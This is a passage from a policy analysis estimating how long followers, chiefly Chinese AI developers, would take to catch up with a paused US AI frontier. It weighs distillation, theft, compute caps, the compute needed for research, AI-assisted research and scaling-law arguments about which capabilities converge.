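A steady lag means that followers are improving as fast as the leaders. If they kept up that speed after the leaders stopped, a follower five months behind would catch up in five months. In general,

catch-up time = lag × (leaders' pace before the halt ÷ follower's pace after it)

A US halt would probably slow followers, because they copy the leaders' methods and learn from the leaders' models, and a halt would stop both from improving. Followers have also been adding compute. DeepSeek, for example, trained V4-Pro with three times as much compute as it used for V3. Followers could keep adding compute after a US halt, but under a compute cap they would have to stop once their training runs reached it.

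Copying methods takes months. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. Several developers also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Methods also spread when researchers change employers or talk to one another. Followers still have to find out which details matter. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

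Progress also seems to come in cycles. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, and others then work out how it did so. By their composite score, the time open-weight models took to match an era's first proprietary model halved from each era to the next. Matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the newest one, so this is consistent with Dborin's flat average.

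Because of these cycles, the timing of a halt matters. If the leaders stopped late in an era, followers would already understand most of what they had to copy, but if the leaders stopped just after a new kind of advance, followers would have to reconstruct it without the later models and publications that usually help. After either halt, followers would have to start the next era themselves, but they could reach the paused frontier without doing so.

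### How distillation works and what it saves

A follower that wants to distil a proprietary model sends it many prompts and stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It discards the poor answers and trains its own model to predict the rest. These are far more useful than average web text because they are mostly correct and concern the tasks the follower cares about.

Erdil explains that more complex methods use the teacher's internals. At every step, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a student can learn to reproduce all of those probabilities instead of only the token the teacher picked. Anyone can do this with an open-weight teacher, but customers of a proprietary model mostly see just the text.

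The early example of DistilBERT, with 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute, suggests an enormous saving. For current models with much broader abilities, Ho's estimate is a several-fold saving, and probably less than tenfold. DeepSeek's own experiment of January 2025, in which it trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, shows how the result depends on the test and on the size of the student:

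| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student lost fewer than five points on MATH but more than 22 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. A developer that looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation reduces the pretraining compute needed by several orders of magnitude, while GPQA Diamond suggests only a several-fold reduction. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

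Distillation needs little data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, or 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Training on them takes so little compute that even a strict cap would hardly restrict it.

### How much followers depend on it

American companies and agencies say that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what the R1 experiment needed.

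In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. They say DeepSeek has run organised distillation campaigns since at least 2024 and used the results to train V3 and R1. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers and proxy services, and switched automatically to another route whenever an American company blocked one.

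The case of Kimi K3 is more contested. US officials accused Moonshot of building it by distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that outside researchers said there was no evidence of this and pointed to the model's own technical innovations. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

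There is good evidence that followers distil, but it doesn't establish how much of their progress comes from distillation. The accusers are competitors or their government, and counting exchanges doesn't show what a model learned from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. Distillation also can't replace the follower's own reinforcement learning, because a model generally has to learn from its own trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task.

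After a halt, the paused models' full capabilities could still be distilled, so a follower several months behind would lose little at first. Its gains from distillation would shrink as it approached their level, since no stronger model would appear. The last part of the gap should therefore take longest to close, and a projection based on the first months of a halt would underestimate the time to parity.

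### A year to catch up if the US halted

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that the raw US lead over China is about four to eight months. But much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America, so the group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted.

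China would then cover four to eight months of the leaders' progress in twelve months. That is a third to two-thirds of the leaders' recent pace. The table shows how the catch-up time changes with both numbers:

| Lag at the halt | Follower keeps the leaders' pace | Two-thirds of it | Half | A third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
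| 8 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 10 months | 10 months | 15 months | 20 months | 30 months |

The one-year estimate is a judgement, and nobody has observed a halt that could test it. The ECI allows a rough check, since closing the average 8-point gap in a year would require 57% of the frontier's rate of 14 points a year. Ivanov's figures for open-weight models were 6.9 points a year at fixed perplexity and 13.3 in total. At those rates, closing the gap would take 14 months and 7 months respectively.

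A follower could therefore plausibly catch up in a year. One that can keep adding compute may need less time, since the slower rate leaves out every improvement in pretraining. But Ivanov's models came out while their teachers were still improving, so both rates could overstate how fast followers would improve during a halt. On private tests, followers trail by eight to ten months, so even at two-thirds of the leaders' pace they would need 12 to 15 months to catch up.

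The estimate also assumes that only the US stops and that China's developers face no compute cap. A cap low enough to restrict them would lengthen the wait. Kimi K2.5 was within two ECI points of GPT-5 about six months after GPT-5's release, and Epoch AI estimates that its training used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would not have affected Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the cap were much lower than the compute used to train these models, the developers would have to match their earlier results with less compute before they could start closing the gap.

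The AI Futures Project thinks a year is enough to make a domestic halt worthwhile. The US could use that time to reduce the risks of more capable systems, and could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. The group thinks an international agreement could provide years, potentially decades, because it would also restrain the followers.

### What would shorten or lengthen that year

Theft would shorten the time needed to catch up the most. A follower that stole a paused model's weights would have the model at once without training it, so a cap on training runs would be no obstacle. Stealing methods would save less time, because the follower would still have to train a model with them, which might take three months. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state. It argues that slowing down and improving security could even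 leave the US with a larger lead than racing would, since China could steal the results of a race soon after the US had them.

Unreleased models have the opposite effect and may make the true lag longer than the measured one. Raschka and Epoch AI both compare models that the public can use, or at least test, and note that companies may have better ones in private. Epoch AI gives safety, business and competition as reasons for holding them back. If the leaders' best internal models were three months ahead of their public ones, a measured lag of four months would really be seven, and followers working at half the leaders' pace would need 14 months to catch up instead of eight. They would also have to close the last part of the gap without a stronger model to learn from, because they can't query unreleased models.

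Followers may have unreleased models too, which would offset some of this. The open-weight lag also differs slightly from China's lag, because some Chinese models are proprietary. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. If more Chinese developers do the same, the open-weight lag will be a less reliable measure of how close China is to the frontier.

The paused models could become harder or easier to access. Their owners could withdraw them or screen customers more strictly. Followers would keep the outputs they had already collected, but they would have no good substitute for the models. Moonshot has no better model to download and distill from, because the strongest open-weight model is its own. The simplest halt that the AI Futures Project proposes would instead make distillation easier. To enforce it, the government could require companies to spend all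 their compute on serving customers, which would increase the supply of outputs that followers want.

Chip supply affects the follower's pace. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. Smuggling and renting chips abroad could help Chinese developers in the meantime. Moonshot expects that losing overseas computing would double the time between its major releases. If each release still brought the same improvement, its pace would halve, and a lag of four to eight months would take eight to 16 months to close.

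Under a low compute cap, a chip shortage would instead mostly limit how many experiments a follower could do before its final training run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in less than two months, so a follower limited to runs of that size would have enough chips for the final run.

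## How much compute the research itself needs

Researchers test new methods by training models, so a compute cap might also slow the discoveries that make the cap less effective. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers used to develop each one. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half of them.

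### Adding up the experiments

Barnett picked these two models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail. The list contains only methods the developers used, including those they carried over from earlier versions. For each method, Barnett found the paper that introduced it, estimated the training compute of every model in its experiments and added up the estimates. The experiments that introduced the transformer took an estimated 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips.

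Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations to develop. Most of these divide a large model among many chips without changing the mathematics, so a few training steps are enough to show that they work. They can still require a lot of hardware, so Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips. One of the nine, PTD-P, used chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

The table counts the innovations that fit under different compute limits. Its last column assumes the real totals were ten times higher, to allow for unpublished experiments.

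| Limit on all experiments for one innovation | Innovations within the limit | Within it at ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 of 36 | 11 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 14 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 18 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 24 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 29 |

Training GPT-2 took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so a limit at that level falls near the middle of the list. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have ruled out about half of the list. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

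Losing half of all innovations would still slow progress a lot. If each one contributed equally, a yearly gain of 10× would fall to 3.2×, and every catch-up time would double. But their contributions differ enormously, and some of the most valuable took a lot of compute to develop. The transformer took little, but the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data took 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, and DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

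Newer innovations also cost more to develop. Compute per innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×), excluding the nine innovations that took almost no operations, while compute per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year. Each of the eight innovations from 2024 used more compute than training GPT-2 did. (Five of the eight were DeepSeek's own, and developers tend to cite their own work.) If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A fixed compute limit that would have allowed half of past innovations would then allow a shrinking share of future ones.

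But these totals measure what researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. Companies with plenty of chips have little reason to keep experiments small. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that take less compute to develop.

A limit on chips might delay many discoveries without preventing them. Of the 36 innovations, 29 each took fewer operations than eight H100s perform in a year at 40% of their top speed, which is about 10^23. The finding about eight H100s is also the weaker of the two, because the catalogue gives hardware figures for only 23 innovations, including only one of the seven that took the most compute.

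### Failed experiments and tests at full size

Papers describe the experiments that worked but rarely mention the failed attempts, which can take far more compute. Barnett therefore treats the totals as lower bounds on what researchers used. If the true figures were ten times higher, a limit of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed 18 innovations instead of 24.

Most of the totals also leave out later work confirming that a method still helps in a larger model. The catalogue has one example of how much compute this can take. OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP to develop fill-in-the-middle, which trains a model to fill a gap in a text. DeepSeek then used another 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to check it.

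Such checks matter because small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other innovations help only at larger scale. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

This problem is smaller for developers whose training runs are capped. The leading companies don't have enough compute to test every idea in a model as large as their next one, so they have to extrapolate from smaller models. A developer with a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run and enough chips for 10^25 FLOP a year could run ten experiments a year at the full permitted size. It would miss methods that help only above the cap, but it couldn't use those anyway.

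A per-run cap is also looser than the one Barnett considered, which limits a developer's total compute over a period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month. Most innovations took many training runs, and a per-run cap doesn't limit their combined compute. A cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would have blocked none of the published experiments in the catalogue, since even the most compute-intensive innovation took 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

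The catalogue doesn't cover post-training or methods that companies keep secret. Barnett thinks post-training experiments may need less compute than pretraining ones, but notes that this could change as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning.

### How far AI labour can replace compute

If AI systems do the research, a developer can have far more research labour without hiring anyone. Whether that makes up for a shortage of compute depends on how well one can replace the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a formula from economics for this, the constant-elasticity production function:

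Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute and L is research labour, human or AI. Each starts at 1, which represents its present level. The weight α, which Forethought sets at 0.5, determines how much compute counts relative to labour.

The substitution parameter ρ determines how well labour can replace compute. When ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so more labour always helps, but each addition helps less. When ρ is below 0, a fixed amount of compute caps progress, however much labour the developer adds.

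The ceiling follows from the formula when ρ is negative. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2, that limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress at most 32 times as fast as today.

| Value of ρ | Speed with 10× the labour | With 1,000× | With 1,000,000× | Ceiling |
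|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.1 | 3.0× | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | none |

The value of ρ makes little difference until labour has grown by much more than tenfold. Beyond that point, it determines whether the acceleration soon ends.

In a post that Forethought responds to, Epoch AI used −0.4 as an example. That figure comes from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing and implies a ceiling of about 6×. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2× and 100×.

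Forethought thinks that a value between −0.2 and 0 is most likely for AI research. The economic estimates come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and nobody has tested the formula over the many orders of magnitude by which AI labour might grow. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median estimate from eight AI researchers was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

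Forethought also argues that compute for experiments isn't really fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer experiments close to that size, yet progress didn't slow. This weakens the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Under a cap, the number of those experiments wouldn't fall, since the largest permitted run would stay the same size.

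These are good reasons to distrust −0.4, but they don't establish a particular alternative. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10× implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. Tadepalli assumes less substitution in a related model, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.64, but that value describes how much the tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest, not how much a shortage of compute for experiments does.

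The two sides disagree about how much compute limits research, but their forecasts overlap. Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year without more hardware. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, puts the chance of a similar gain at about 15%.

By the same formula, if a limit on chips cut research compute tenfold and labour stayed the same, progress would fall to between 24 and 32% of its former pace for any ρ from −0.4 to 0. A yearly gain of 10× would shrink to about 2×. A cap on individual training runs wouldn't have this effect.

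### How much AI speeds up research now

AI can also save compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data. The tested model proposed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code every time. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours of computation, or about 6 × 10^19 FLOP at 40% of the chip's top speed. That is slightly more than the original transformer experiments used.

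Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison group was 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and budget. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human result on each task with 2.3 times less compute on average (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

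The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the compute used, has improved much more slowly. That measure doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration, even though recent models reach an expert's result much sooner.

The tasks are also easier than most real research because each has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. The difference was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had worked with the score available. If Opus 5.5 also lost half its efficiency, it would be only slightly better than the best experts.

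None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invented method, meaning one with a component absent from the literature. Most combined or tuned published ideas. The same was true of the human experts, so the result may reflect what people attempt in 40 GPU-hours more than a lack of originality in AI. Skill at combining known methods is still useful to a developer catching up with a paused frontier, and invention matters more after it has caught up.

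Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that in September, AI wrote 91.3% of the company's code changes, but only 11.9% of proposed changes went through with little human direction.

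On 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI systems help people design, train and debug successor systems. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

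The two statements are compatible because AI can do a large share of the work without much changing the overall pace, if compute or human decisions slow the rest. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after four Gemini 4 releases in about five weeks, so the effect may have grown since the October report. But a faster release schedule is weak evidence of faster algorithmic progress, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for it in these accounts.

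*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that AI does not yet help research enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and they think the figure is rising.

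Their estimate leaves out the gains from choosing experiments better. When Jaffe and Sherburn include these gains, progress becomes self-sustaining for most plausible values, but only if AI runs the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the result holds only under favourable assumptions, and it fails once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

### The yearly gain with and without AI researchers

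If research runs s times as fast, a developer makes s years of progress each year, so the yearly efficiency factor g becomes g^s and every catch-up time is divided by s.

If TasteVal's 2.3× figure applied to all of a follower's experiments, the effect would be equivalent to having 2.3 times as much research compute. Forethought's formula would then give a speed-up of about 1.5× for any ρ between −0.4 and 0.

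| Speed of research | 5× a year becomes | 10× a year becomes | Time to close a 100× gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the recent pace | 2.2× | 3.2× | 4.0 to 5.7 years |
| Recent pace | 5× | 10× | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| 1.5 times (experiments 2.3× as efficient) | 11× | 32× | 1.3 to 1.9 years |
| 2.8 times (ten times the labour, ρ = −0.2) | 91× | 630× | 9 to 12 months |

If followers may use frontier-level models for research, the evidence from 2026 suggests a result between the second and third rows. Google DeepMind's October finding supports the second row, and TasteVal supports the third if its results apply to larger and messier projects. The last row requires AI to add ten times as much useful labour across the whole research process, which no company has reported. At that pace, the length of the final training run would also start to matter, because DeepSeek-V3's took almost two months.

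A pause at the frontier limits how much this help can grow, because the paused models don't get better and followers can't have a stronger AI researcher until they build one themselves. They can run more copies or let the models think for longer, but the gains may be small. Making Opus 5.0 reason more between experiments improved its efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and cost 53% more, but the margin of error included no improvement. Any self-sustaining acceleration is therefore more likely to begin after followers pass the paused frontier than while they are catching up.

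If followers aren't allowed to use such models, the recent pace of 5× to 10× a year is the better guide to their progress. Those figures come mostly from years when AI contributed little to research, so progress without its help shouldn't be much slower.

Withholding only the paused models would have less effect, since followers could still use their own. On TasteVal's trend, efficiency doubles twice in six months, so a model six months behind the frontier would be about 0.6 times as efficient as the best experts, compared with 2.3 times for Opus 5.5. It would still be cheap and would improve as the follower caught up.

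Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a temporary restriction of this sort on 30 November. Huxiu reports that a company could not use a breakthrough model to research its successor for 60 to 90 days after training it. At TasteVal's current rate, a delay of that length would set efficiency back by at most one doubling, and developers could keep using their older models in the meantime.

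## Which capabilities converge at a fixed budget

The lead that extra compute gives one developer over another can shrink on one measure of ability while growing on another. Two papers from a group at MIT explain why. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that developers with small budgets will end up with models nearly as good as the largest companies', because each further increase in compute improves a model less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is true only for some measures of ability.

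### A constant $1,000 against growing budgets

The 2025 paper compares two developers who each start by spending $1,000 on a training run. One spends the same amount every year, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both benefit equally from cheaper hardware and better methods. After t years, the difference between their losses is

loss gap = A × [C0 × (g_a × g_h)^t]^(−α) − A × [C0 × (g_a × g_h × g_i)^t]^(−α)

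The first term is the follower's loss and the second is the leader's. Both leave out the 1.7 of loss that no amount of compute removes, because it cancels out. C0 is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10^20 FLOP. The yearly gain from better methods, g_a, is 2.8×, from the 2024 study of language models. Compute per dollar grows by g_h (1.4×) a year, and the leader's spending by g_i (3.57×). A (1,070) and α (0.155) come from a Chinchilla-type scaling law, and α sets how quickly loss falls as compute grows.

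At the start, both developers have a loss of 1,070 × (10^20)^(−0.155), or 0.85, above the floor. A year later, effective compute has grown 3.9-fold for the follower and 14-fold for the leader. With these values, the gap rises for about three years and then shrinks:

| Year | Leader's spending per run | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
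| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The formula for the peak is

years to the peak = ln[ln(g_a × g_h × g_i) ÷ ln(g_a × g_h)] ÷ (α × ln g_i)

This puts the peak at 3.3 years. The timing depends heavily on α, and an older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057 delays the peak to nine or ten years.

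Although the loss gap shrinks, the follower keeps falling further behind in time. The leader reached the follower's year-10 loss after 5.2 years, so the follower is 4.8 years behind in year 10, and it is more than seven years behind by year 15. The leader's spending can't continue on this path for much longer, since a single run in year 20 would cost over $100 trillion.

Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence in 2025. Models within a fixed price range for users were catching up with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But when the team used parameter count as a rough stand-in for the training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

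### Accuracy and the number of errors left

Loss is hard to interpret on its own, so Fogelson and colleagues connect it to mistakes. Suppose an answer takes T tokens and the model gets each of them right with probability e^(−L), where L is its loss above the floor. If the tokens are independent, then

accuracy = e^(−L × T)

When L × T is small, the error rate is approximately L × T, so halving the error rate means halving the loss. Loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.155), so halving it takes 2^(1 ÷ 0.155), or about 90, times as much compute. Reducing the error rate tenfold takes almost three million times as much.

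For the two developers above, the formula gives these results on questions with a one-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option:

| Year | Follower's errors per 1,000 answers | Leader's errors per 1,000 answers | Difference in accuracy | Follower's errors ÷ leader's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 255 | 104 | 15 points | 2.5 |
| 10 | 97 | 14 | 8 points | 7 |
| 15 | 35 | 2 | 3 points | 19 |

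The follower's accuracy gets closer to the leader's even as the ratio between their error rates grows. In year 15, someone who checks every answer would gain little from using the leader's model. A company that acts on a million unchecked answers would get about 35,000 mistakes from the follower's model and fewer than 2,000 from the leader's.

The leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks with several steps, as Gundlach and colleagues also found. In year 10, the follower gets a single answer right 90% of the time and the leader 99%. If a task needs five right answers in a row, the follower succeeds 60% of the time and the leader 93%.

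The 90-fold figure applies to halving errors through pretraining scale alone, but post-training can remove errors without lowering loss. In practice, token errors also aren't independent, because a model can correct an earlier mistake, or one early mistake can ruin the rest of an answer.

### Scores with and without a ceiling

Fogelson and colleagues turn this into a general rule for two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. If a score rises with compute and has a ceiling, the difference between the developers always shrinks to zero, because both approach the same maximum. A score P(C) without a ceiling converges only if P(C) ÷ log log C tends to zero as compute grows. (The proof also requires the score's growth to be reasonably regular.)

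The double logarithm appears because compute grows exponentially. After a large number of years t, the logarithm of the leader's effective compute is about t × ln(14) and the follower's is about t × ln(3.9). The difference between these keeps growing, but taking the logarithm again leaves a constant difference of ln[ln(14) ÷ ln(3.9)], or about 0.66. For the difference to disappear, a score has to grow more slowly than log log C, which rises by only 0.7 when compute goes from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP.

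Most scores without a ceiling grow much faster. Capability on the scale behind the ECI rises with the logarithm of compute. Under Ho and colleagues' estimate of the return on compute, a leader that multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year would gain about 0.21 units a year on a follower with constant spending, or the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 every five years. The length of task a model can complete at a given success rate also has no ceiling, because it grows roughly as the inverse of the error rate per step.

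Elo ratings, which measure relative strength in games, behave the same way. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two single-player games at Google DeepMind. To rate the agents, they ran each one on the same set of levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 241 rating points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 224 points means winning about 78% of matches. The trend predicted the results of training runs up to 100 times larger, although Zheng and colleagues doubt that every game has such a trend.

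The same ability can also be measured on a scale with a ceiling. A chess program's rating can keep rising, but its win rate against the human world champion can't exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now beat world champions, so extra compute no longer matters for beating humans, though it still matters for beating other programs.

### What changes when the leader stops

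Both papers let the leader keep improving, so neither describes a pause. In an appendix, Gundlach and colleagues consider a leader whose spending growth slows or halts after five years, and find that this barely changes the loss gap. But in their formula, better methods and cheaper hardware still benefit both developers, so if only spending stopped growing in year 5, the leader would keep its 580-fold lead in effective compute indefinitely.

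If the leader instead stopped improving its model altogether in year 5, the follower would match its effective compute 4.7 years later. It would then match the leader on every score that depends only on effective compute, whether or not the score has a ceiling. A follower with a cap on operations instead of dollars would need 7.8 years, because it could not use cheaper hardware to train with more compute.

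The type of score still affects how close the follower appears along the way. Halfway through the 4.7 years, the loss gap has shrunk by more than 60%, from 0.18 to 0.07, but half the wait remains. Test accuracy can be even more misleading near its ceiling. A follower at 96% accuracy is only two points behind a paused model at 98%, but it makes twice as many errors. By the scaling law above, it needs about 90 times more effective compute to catch up, which takes about two years if effective compute grows 10× a year and four if it grows 3×.

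The last part of the gap may not matter for safety. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some dangerous abilities cause most of their harm once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through a hazardous procedure. If the paused model is well past that threshold, a follower will cross it before reaching parity. Other risks depend on relative strength, such as when attackers and defenders both use AI, so a small gap can still matter.

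A follower takes longer to catch up if the frontier slows but doesn't stop. If the frontier's effective compute still doubles every year while the follower's grows tenfold, the gap shrinks by a factor of five each year. A 100× gap then takes 2.9 years to close, compared with two years if the frontier were paused. If the frontier grows faster than the follower, it stays ahead, and the difference fades only on scores that meet the conditions above.

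All of this assumes that better methods can fully substitute for compute. That assumption may be reasonable for solving mathematics problems, but it works poorly for remembering facts.

### Rare facts need parameters

A model can't deduce what year a small museum opened, so it has to store the answer, which takes parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites experiments that estimate a language model's capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Storing the exact year takes about 9 bits, even if the model already knows that the museum opened between 1500 and 2025.

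Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, removed the ambiguous ones, and used the rest to compare 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and size alone explained 91% of the variation in accuracy between models.

Newer models recalled hardly any more than older models of the same size. In a sample of 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at constant size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). At that rate, a model would need about ten years of progress to recall as much as one ten times its size, or about four years at the top of the interval. Over a similar set of models, scores on the science questions in GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 points a month.

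*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on size with a different test. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked the references against public databases. For 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, size and the number of publications on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. Within a single model family, these two factors explained 74 to 94%. A follower could therefore probably improve recall of a chosen subject by training on more text about it, but that would leave less capacity for other subjects.

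A compute cap limits operations, though, and a mixture-of-experts model can add parameters without adding many operations. In Li's data, total parameters predicted these models' recall better than the parameters used per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses per token. By Li's estimate, that could add nearly 20 points over a dense model with the same compute per token. The real benefit may be smaller, since a model also has to see a fact often enough during training to learn it. But a developer with enough memory to run very large sparse models can avoid part of the size limit.

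### Reasoning, distillation and search as substitutes

Longer reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has stored but fails to recall from facts it never stored. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Frontier models such as GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. With reasoning, they failed on 11 to 12%.

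Li found a much smaller benefit, averaging 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, and none on the most obscure questions. The two results are compatible if many of Li's harder questions concern facts that most models never stored.

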